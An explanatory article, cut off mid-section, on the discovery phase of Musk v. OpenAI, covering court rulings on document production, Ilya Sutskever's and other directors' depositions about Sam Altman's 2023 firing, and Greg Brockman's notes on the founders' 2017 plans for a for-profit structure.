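# Discovery in Musk v. OpenAI: the depositions and documents obtained by Marc Toberoff and his co-counsel

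## What was the lawsuit about, and how did Musk's lawyers get OpenAI's internal records?

*Musk v. Altman* was a federal lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a profit-making business. OpenAI develops ChatGPT. Musk helped found it in 2015, left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He filed the suit in the Northern District of California in August 2024, and in May 2026 a jury found he had sued too late. His lawyers made heavy use of discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side can compel documents and testimony from the other and from third parties. They obtained records of the OpenAI board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023 and of the founders' private discussions about the nonprofit.

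### The founding and the money

District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed history in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Musk, Altman, Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The founders agreed that the organisation would not exist for anyone's private gain. Musk and Altman became co-chairs.

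Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) gives a total of more than $44 million, and Fortune (2025) gives around $45 million, but the lower figure is better supported because Gonzalez Rogers took it from the undisputed record. He gave the money indirectly, first through YC.org, which sponsored OpenAI until OpenAI obtained tax-exempt status, and then through donor-advised funds, accounts whose holder recommends grants but no longer owns the assets. OpenAI later argued that this route ended any legal tie between Musk and his gifts.

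By 2017 the founders feared that AGI would need more capital than donors would supply. They discussed a for-profit affiliate, and Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. Musk alleged that his co-founders assured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while they planned otherwise. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) said that Musk had himself favoured a for-profit, provided he could be chief executive, own most of the equity and control the board, and that he quit when the others refused. OpenAI also alleged that he had pledged $1 billion and delivered far less. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it.

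### Two suits and a shrinking list of claims

Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024. Another lawyer, Iian Jablon, worked on that case and swore the declaration supporting *Plaintiff Elon Musk's Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman* (2024), which requested a different judge. Musk dropped the state suit, as Gizmodo noted, and sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024 with a complaint listing fifteen claims (Musk, 2024). That November he expanded the complaint to twenty-six claims. He also added Microsoft as a defendant, and xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who worked for him, as plaintiffs.

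Marc Toberoff, who runs the firm Toberoff & Associates in Malibu, then asked the court to freeze OpenAI's restructuring until trial. He signed *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) on 29 November, supported it with his own declaration and argued it in February 2025. The motion's weak point was the lack of a signed contract. Ortutay and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped* that Toberoff explained this by saying the donations were "built on trust", and that the judge remarked on so large a sum resting on a "handshake".

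The judge refused the injunction on 4 March 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She wrote that it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust at all, and that the founders' emails were "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves. She also offered an expedited schedule on the core claims. Without a written agreement, Musk needed discovery to show from OpenAI's own papers and witnesses what its leaders had promised and what they had meant.

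Four claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained when OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment that October. The central one was breach of charitable trust, which means violating a legal duty to use donated property for the charitable purpose the donor intended. To prove that such a trust exists, a plaintiff needs evidence of the donor's intent to create it, identifiable property, and a charitable purpose. The other claims were fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. The fraud claim concerned promises made with no intention of keeping them. Constructive fraud is misleading someone to whom one owes a special duty, even without intent to deceive, and unjust enrichment is keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

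All four claims survived summary judgment in January 2026, but only two reached the jury. On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk withdraw both fraud claims, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the jury's verdict on the other two would be advisory and that the judge would make the final decision.

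### The lawyers

Toberoff's share of the work is easy to overstate because he was the lawyer reporters quoted. After Musk's claims survived summary judgment, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quoted his press statement about "knowingly false assurances," including its closing line from *Macbeth*. But his colleague Jaymie Parkkinen signed the firm's most contentious discovery letter.

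Steven Molo of a second firm, MoloLamken, did much of the questioning. He led the deposition of Sutskever, examined Musk at trial and cross-examined Altman. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for *The Verge*, described Molo accusing Altman of lying on the stand about Musk's Tesla proposal. Altman had said in his deposition that he was unsure about the proposal. One of the main uses of a deposition is to commit a witness to an account under oath, months before the jury hears it. OpenAI's lawyers, from Morrison & Foerster and from Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, could also question witnesses at every deposition.

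### How discovery works

In American civil lawsuits, the parties find the evidence themselves, and a judge steps in when they disagree. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party obtain any material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case, and not privileged (as confidential legal advice usually is). The standard for relevance is low. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) that a document need not prove or disprove anything by itself. That order was issued in a separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies X and xAI against Apple and OpenAI. Proportionality limits requests more than relevance does, since judges weigh the likely benefit of a search against its burden and expense.

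A lawyer begins with a written request for documents. The other side must hand over those in its "possession, custody, or control", and control can extend to documents that someone else stores. The lawyers then settle which people, called custodians, will have their files searched, and which search terms to use on their emails and messages. The responding side normally chooses the custodians, and an opponent who wants to add one must show that the person probably has relevant evidence not already produced. In the Texas case, X and xAI won access to the files of Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, but not those of its chief executive, Tim Cook, because they could not explain what Cook would have that Federighi lacked.

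People and companies outside the suit receive subpoenas, which are demands for documents or testimony backed by the court's authority. Lawyers usually take depositions after they get the documents, so that they can show them to the witness.

Gonzalez Rogers's standing order required lawyers with a discovery dispute to confer in person or by video and then file one joint letter. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ruled on these disputes, and the loser could ask Gonzalez Rogers to review his decision. Her review was deferential. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) reported that she upheld his order for Sutskever to hand over a memo criticising Brockman, finding that Hixson "did not act contrary to law".

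Parties commonly mark sensitive documents as confidential when they hand them to the other side. A lawyer who wants to rely on one in a filing submits it under seal, which keeps it from the public while the judge considers whether the secrecy is justified. Gonzalez Rogers was still ruling on sealing requests in March 2026, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Musk's lawyers could therefore have a document for months before outsiders saw it.

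### The letters of June 2025

Most of these steps went wrong in June 2025. The two sides conferred on 12 and 13 June, and on 14 June Musk's lawyers disclosed the search terms and email accounts they were using. By their account, they proposed on the afternoon of 18 June that OpenAI disclose its own search terms and accounts in exchange. At nine that evening, OpenAI's lawyers sent their half of a joint letter, declared an impasse and demanded an answer by noon on 20 June, the day after a federal holiday. Musk's lawyers asked them to withdraw the letter, but OpenAI's lawyers filed it on their own.

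OpenAI complained to the judge that Musk's lawyers did not plan to collect any documents from Musk himself and were refusing to collect the emails in his accounts at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, his brain-implant company. OpenAI said this had forced it to subpoena the companies.

Parkkinen wrote in reply on 22 June that Musk's lawyers had searched their client's emails and were searching his phone, and that "Mr. Musk does not use a computer." In *Elon Musk's lawyers claim he doesn't use a computer*, Nolan (2025) compared that statement with Musk's own posts on X. A month earlier, Musk had written that he was still using his "ancient PC laptop", and in February he had announced that he had bought a new one. The posts do not show that either machine held anything relevant, but Musk's lawyers needed a better reason for leaving computers out of the search than a claim he had publicly contradicted.

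On the company accounts, Parkkinen argued that Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink were third parties already preparing to produce documents with the plaintiffs' help. SpaceX was best placed to spot sensitive material because it works with NASA and the armed forces. He called the question "entirely academic" because OpenAI would receive the same emails either way.

Parkkinen then made the same complaint about Altman. Musk's lawyers had subpoenaed investment entities that Altman owned and controlled, including Altman Family LLC, and alleged that he had used them to invest covertly in companies doing business with OpenAI. Parkkinen wrote that OpenAI had produced nothing from these entities and would not say whether it planned to search them. He argued that if Musk had to search his companies' records, Altman should have to do the same. This argument gave some support for searching Altman's entities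 too, but it gave Musk no reason to withhold his own mail.

### Musk's emails and his associates' texts

On 1 July, Hixson ruled that Musk controlled his business email accounts at the companies he helped to run, so an ordinary document request covered them. Law360's *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025) summarised the ruling as finding that the emails were not in the hands of third parties and that Musk was responsible for producing them. Under a subpoena, each company would have run its own search and raised its own objections, but now Musk had to answer to the court for the result. Judge Ray relied on the ruling in Texas in May 2026, when he ordered X and xAI to produce Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails to OpenAI.

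OpenAI also wanted the messages of Jared Birchall and Zilis, who were both close to Musk. Birchall runs Musk's family office and directs his foundation, according to Gizmodo. Zilis, who has children with Musk, had worked for him while sitting on OpenAI's board. Their texts could show what Musk knew of OpenAI's for-profit plans and when, which bore on whether he had met the statute of limitations, the deadline for suing.

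In June, Toberoff's firm declined to accept a subpoena on Birchall's behalf, saying it had no authority to do so. By September, OpenAI was accusing Birchall and Zilis of a "repeated failure to honor commitments", and they conceded delays in collecting Birchall's texts and Zilis's Gmail, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk associates Zilis, Birchall must produce documents as depositions loom* (2025). Altman's lawyers asked for the messages within 72 hours and for an extra deposition of anyone who missed the deadline.

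On 22 September, the week of Musk's deposition, a federal judge found the production of his texts with the pair unreasonably slow. The judge ordered all three to search every message between them instead of filtering by search term. Swift (2025) called this step rare in *Musk texts face close US court scrutiny after OpenAI cites 'paltry' production*. The following February, OpenAI (2026) cited the order in the Texas case as evidence that courts had criticised Musk's conduct in discovery.

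### The records on Altman's firing

In the July ruling that helped Musk's lawyers most, Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's firing, agreeing that they were relevant to the charitable trust and fraud claims (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). He also granted discovery into alleged conflicts of interest by Altman and Brockman. *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (MLex, 2025) reported that Musk had to produce documents supporting the contract he said OpenAI had broken. OpenAI denied that the contract existed.

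Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and made his last payment in September 2020, more than three years before the board fired Altman. The firing could still matter to a case about his donations, because a charitable trust binds whoever holds the property for as long as they hold it. A breach can therefore come long after the gift. Musk's amended complaint alleged that Altman and Brockman had filled the board with allies until independent directors were a minority, and that Microsoft had gained a non-voting seat that let it watch its investment. Microsoft's observer took that seat in November 2023, the month of the firing. Documents showing why the nonprofit's directors removed Altman, and how he came back, could help show whether the nonprofit still governed the business.

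The connection to the fraud claims is less direct. Evidence that Altman misled his directors in 2023 might make a jury doubt his earlier assurances to Musk, but it would not prove they were false when he gave them in 2017. That gap did not prevent discovery, because Musk's lawyers only had to show relevance, but it would matter much more once they had to prove their case.

In response to a related request for its planning documents on the for-profit restructuring, OpenAI argued that the documents deserved protection because they could influence a future takeover bid by Musk or future investment by Microsoft. The worry was reasonable, since Musk ran a competitor and had already offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. On 9 September, the magistrate judge nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce the documents (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk*). Less than two weeks earlier,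 he had put off OpenAI's own request for more discovery into Musk's offer and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

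## What did Sutskever and other witnesses say about the firing of Sam Altman?

Hixson's July ruling also let the lawyers question witnesses about the firing under oath. The most detailed account came from Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when he voted to remove Altman. He gave his deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. Only excerpts of the transcript are public, and the main set covers about thirty of more than 350 pages. A few more passages emerged in January 2026, when partial depositions of most of the main figures became public (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). The missing pages may qualify some of the answers below.

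### The Altman memo

Molo questioned Sutskever about Exhibit 19, a 52-page memo that Sutskever had sent in 2023 to OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that he had believed this and had told the directors so before sending the memo. He answered "Termination" when Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate.

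Sutskever said he wrote the memo at the directors' request. He first thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, then said it came from either D'Angelo or all three directors together. He remembered being asked whether he had screenshots. He did not send the memo to the full board, which included Altman and Brockman. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks.

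Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy later in the deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning because, he said, removal was not feasible until a series of departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported, from his trial testimony of 11 May, that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. The deposition excerpts support a weaker claim, that he thought about removal for a year and then collected screenshots once the directors asked. Reuters also reported his testimony that he had discussed Altman's removal with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, "for a long time".

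### What Sutskever knew at first hand

Eddy, questioning Sutskever for OpenAI, spent much of her time on where the memo's allegations came from. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that the board's process had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Eddy replied that the magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant, a ruling that Musk's lawyers had won.

Sutskever had already told Molo that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. Answering Eddy, he said she was also the source of several claims he had made in his own words. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this when describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, so the directors received the claim at third hand at best. He had also written, again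 based on what Murati told him, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. He said it "didn't occur to" him to check this with Brockman, his colleague at OpenAI.

The memo listed people the directors might want to interview. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up on two of them, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. To his knowledge, nobody on the board spoke to a third, Peter Welinder. Sutskever had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman that he described in the memo.

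Sutskever's most serious concession concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. In the memo he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, thought the model had to go through the company's safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He admitted that he had only thought he knew Altman's position on it. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not retract the accusation and said he had learned no new facts that changed his view.

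Sutskever's other complaints came from his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands by Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, to run all research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought the demands were unfair but did not know their exact terms. These episodes support a charge that Altman avoided conflict by telling people different things, but they are much weaker evidence for everything else in the memo.

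### Murati's testimony

Murati could better describe the GPT-4 Turbo episode because she had taken part in it. In her recorded deposition, which the jury saw on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department did not think the model needed the safety board's review. She testified that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had checked with Kwon and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

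Murati's account filled much of the gap in Sutskever's because she had heard directly from both Altman and Kwon. But she did not hear what Kwon had told Altman, so Altman might have invented the legal advice or misunderstood it. She described the discrepancy as a "misalignment" between the two men.

Murati also said that Altman had undermined her and pitted executives against each other, but she had wanted him back. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, recorded her saying that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process. She added that the problems with Altman continued after his return. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that Murati's records "mostly confuse her own story". Her positions are compatible,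 since she could distrust Altman and still think that removing him suddenly would wreck the company. But they make her an awkward witness for anyone arguing that the board acted well.

### The directors' own reasons

The directors had complaints that did not depend on Murati's screenshots. In an exchange from McCauley's deposition that Heath published, a lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

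- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not disclosed that a GPT-4 test went out in India without review by the joint safety board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft.
- He had not told the board before ChatGPT's release.
- He had wrongly claimed that McCauley said Toner should obviously leave the board.
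- He had misreported the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo.

The lawyer supplied most of the wording, including "misrepresentation", and McCauley mostly answered yes. But she mentioned screenshots only for the last incident. The other five concerned what Altman had told the directors, kept from them or said about them, so most of her list would have remained even if OpenAI had completely discredited Sutskever's memo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, says Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one of the three enhancements.

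Her most quoted remark, about a "toxic culture of lying", is weaker evidence. The jury watched her recorded testimony on 7 May (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). In it she said employees were copying Altman's dishonesty, but added "as was being reported to me". The Mendocino Voice (2026) described her as nervous and at times halting.

Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever contacted her about his concerns. She named no single cause. Fortune (2026) reported that the board described "a pattern of behavior" covering Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In the deposition passages that Heath published, Toner gave examples from the board's own business.

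In April 2023, Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and he should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product built on language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had already agreed that the conflict it would not accept was close involvement with a company training its own competing models, and Quora was not training any. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing trouble inside the company. Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo, but Toner later learned that Altman had not tried to solve the problem. She inferred that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. The emails she described would show whether their stated reasons had shifted.

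The directors learned from another email exchange that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, which he had not disclosed while serving as a supposedly independent director. At trial he said that he never received money from the fund and had owned it temporarily, for tax reasons, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). His explanation does not answer Toner's complaint that he had failed to disclose his ownership.

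Toner also objected to Altman's idea of giving several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, whom Altman expected to return to the board. She thought the idea showed "total disregard for the board's independence." But Altman had raised it with the directors and dropped it when they objected, so it is weak evidence that he concealed things from them.

Three directors gave similar accounts of ChatGPT's release. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that all its members had voiced "extreme concern". Her ties to Musk are a reason for caution about her evidence generally, but Toner and McCauley, who had no such ties, supported her on this point.

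Altman gave the jury a different account. He said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. He called the episode "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That answer was mainly about intent, so a jury could accept it and still believe that the directors had received wrong or incomplete information.

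### The days after the firing

Sutskever told Eddy that the removal process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way. Executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever recalled her saying so even more directly. He could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

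Toner's remark sounds less strange given how OpenAI was set up. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists a 2018 term sheet among the trial exhibits. In it, OpenAI told investors that its directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit, so the directors could in principle put the mission before the survival of the business. Sutskever withdrew his support for the firing because he thought the mission required OpenAI to survive. Fortune reported that he gave the same reason at trial for signing the letter that called for Altman's return.

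Sutskever also described brief talks that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario Amodei had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, with his sister Daniela after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He joined a call with the Amodeis in which Anthropic expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the proposal went no further. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive.

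Toner disputed this publicly, writing "This part is false" in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She said she had not made the call happen and disagreed that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. Her first point contradicts press accounts more than it contradicts Sutskever, who had said he did not know who made the approach. Her second directly contradicts him, and both were on the board at the time. Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to Sutskever's account.

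Eddy led up to the merger questions by asking about Toner's links to people around Anthropic and about an article she published in October 2023. Sutskever remembered the article as praising Anthropic and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and, at one point, supported it. This testimony gave OpenAI an alternative account of the firing, in which a director sympathetic to a competitor had her own quarrel with Altman. That account does not explain why D'Angelo and McCauley also voted to remove him.

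After Altman returned, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Sutskever, who gave the investigators an interview, said he had no reason to doubt the committee's independence but was too removed to judge their work. McCauley was less confident about Taylor's independence. Altman had earlier proposed him for the board, and she recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Zilis complained at trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

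### Sutskever's stake and the Brockman memo

Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI when he testified, and he said the stake had gained value since he left. He refused to give a figure, on Agnolucci's instructions. Asked who was paying his legal fees, he said he had received no bills and thought OpenAI was probably paying, "because I don't know who else it would be". He said he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone at OpenAI.

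Other evidence indicated the size of Sutskever's stake. During the 2023 crisis, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included, which implies a stake of about $4 billion. At trial Sutskever put it at about $7 billion, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. A stake that large gave him a reason to protect the company, which makes his continued criticism of Altman more credible. His concessions to Eddy about second-hand evidence and a rushed process suited OpenAI, but they were specific and some were embarrassing to him, so his financial interest alone is not a good reason to dismiss them.

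Sutskever also confirmed that he had drafted a second memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board, and that his lawyers had a copy. At the end of the session, Molo declared the deposition still open because Sutskever's lawyers had not produced the memo. Agnolucci answered that Musk's lawyers had known about it from press reports and from one of their own exhibits but had never asked for it. She refused to bring her client back, and Molo said he would go to the court.

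Hixson sided with Musk's lawyers on 17 October. He reasoned that the public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting", so the lawyers had no basis for thinking a copy survived until Sutskever testified. He also found the memo relevant, and ordered Sutskever to produce it and to sit for a second deposition about his stake in OpenAI. *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that this included the value of his stock. *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (MLex, 2025) wrongly described the document as a memo by Brockman. Sutskever wrote it about Brockman, as he had testified and as MLex correctly reported two weeks later.

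Sutskever resisted both parts of the order. He offered to let Musk's lawyers review the memo under strict confidentiality and to sit for a narrowly limited video deposition, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*. He argued that the order invaded his financial privacy and ignored earlier agreements about what he had to produce. Musk's lawyers asked Hixson to start contempt proceedings. *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now* (Koenig, 2025) reported that Hixson refused on 29 October. His earlier order had set no firm deadline, so he gave Sutskever until 5 November to comply, unless the district court paused the order. Two days later Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order, noting that the board had reviewed the memo before it fired Altman.

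Sutskever had lost his challenge and faced a deadline to hand over the memo, but no public record confirms that he did. Neither memo is publicly available in full. Journalists have read both and quoted a few lines, and the deposition excerpts contain short passages from the one about Altman. At the deposition, Sutskever's lawyers kept the marked exhibit of the Altman memo and asked for the other copies back. Neither memo appears among the trial exhibits that The Verge had listed by 1 May 2026, ten days before Sutskever testified.

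## What do the internal documents show about the plan for the nonprofit?

Musk's lawyers had much fuller records of the founders' 2017 dispute over the nonprofit. They had emails among the four founders and the private notes that Brockman typed on his laptop, which are separate from Sutskever's memo about him. Brockman had kept this journal since 2010, and OpenAI handed over hundreds of pages of it. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that nobody outside the case knew the journal existed until January 2026. Musk had written or received most of the important emails, but the notes were new to him. His lawyers used the notes to argue that Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit while planning to convert it.

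### The plan for a b-corp

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit form before OpenAI launched. On 20 November 2015 he told Altman it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. A C corp is an ordinary American company. In December 2016 he wrote to associates at Neuralink that choosing a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move", according to an exhibit listed in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

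By July 2017 Musk and his co-founders were openly discussing a change to OpenAI's nonprofit structure. Sutskever told him on 12 July that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. The next day, Brockman texted Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, that Musk had said a nonprofit "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Brockman emailed Musk a plan for a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and a for-profit from 2018. Musk did not object and said he had "a tentative game plan" of his own.

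They fell out over control. In August, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI after the first two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. Later that month, Birchall wrote that he had withheld Musk's usual quarterly gift of $5 million, and Musk told him to continue.

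On 4 September Zilis texted Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent of the new company. That month Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.2 percent of the shares and the other three founders 11 percent each. In an email of 13 September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. He envisaged a board of up to 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

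Altman testified in 2026 that Musk would not sign a contract making his control temporary, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Brockman told the jury that Musk had rejected proposals to limit his authority, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026). Both men were defendants, but Musk's own email confirms that he wanted control at the start.

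Musk also began setting up the company. He texted Zilis and others that they should "get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp". "B Corp" was the founders' shorthand for a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. On 15 September Birchall registered one named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

### The September assurances

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions.

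Musk replied that he had had enough. He told them to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". He added that his earlier terms were no longer on offer. His quarterly gifts had already stopped, though he kept paying the rent.

Altman answered, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Gonzalez Rogers dated this reply to 21 September in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The date in OpenAI's published copy is 20 September, with the same time, to the minute, as two messages from Musk, which looks like a copying error.

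Musk received the other September assurances through Zilis. She told him that Altman was "great with keeping" the nonprofit, that Brockman would like to continue with it, and that Brockman and Sutskever knew they would have to guarantee that they "won't go off doing something else". Gonzalez Rogers described Brockman's assurance as an email he sent to Zilis, while OpenAI called it a second-hand report. Field lists the exhibit as an exchange between Zilis and Musk, which fits OpenAI's description better.

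OpenAI (2025) argued that these statements were at best "expressions of present feeling". Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Eddy went further in her closing argument, saying no evidence showed any commitment by OpenAI's leaders to keep it a nonprofit. The September messages partly support her, because Musk had asked for a firm commitment and received an expression of enthusiasm, along with a warning from his own employee that his co-founders still owed him a guarantee. But a person can lie about a present feeling, so it mattered what Altman and Brockman thought in private.

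### Two versions of the September call

Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's notes of a September 2017 call to show that Musk had defended the nonprofit, writing that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". On 16 January 2026, OpenAI published a longer passage from the notes in *The truth Elon left out*. The passage covers a conversation between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, apparently held shortly before Birchall registered the new company.

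In the longer version, Musk says they must work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", and immediately adds that it would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something". He calls the work his top priority for the coming weeks and ends by promising to sort out "the details of the whole B-corp thing" the next day.

This context seriously undermines Musk's lawyers' use of the quotation. Musk was describing what OpenAI should become, and the word "remain" came from his lawyers. Gonzalez Rogers had used the phrase in much the same way in her order, a day before OpenAI's post. The fuller notes make it hard to argue that in September 2017 Musk thought any for-profit company would betray the purpose of his gifts.

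Part of Musk's position still holds. He wanted the new company to have a philanthropic purpose, worried about losing the "moral high ground", and said the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". OpenAI also overstated what he had accepted when it wrote that he had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". Today a nonprofit controls OpenAI's for-profit company, and nobody in the published passage proposes that. Sutskever raised the idea of keeping the nonprofit and adding a C-corp, but he preferred a new entity "beholden to the mission", and Musk said that sounded better. Musk was also willing to join a b-corp that he would control, but that did not mean he would accept one without him.

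### Brockman's notes of 6 November

By OpenAI's account, Musk sent new terms through Zilis in early October. He wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit colleagues away. They considered the terms but never accepted them. They asked Zilis whether a b-corp with Musk was still possible, and she said it might be, but not for six to nine months. A few weeks later, Musk began urging them to merge OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI described these talks in its post but did not publish messages from the talks.

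Brockman wrote his most important entry on 6 November 2017, partly before and partly after a meeting with Musk. In the first part, he wrote that Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy with a nonprofit. Altman had told the two of them that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman concluded that "we truly want the b-corp".

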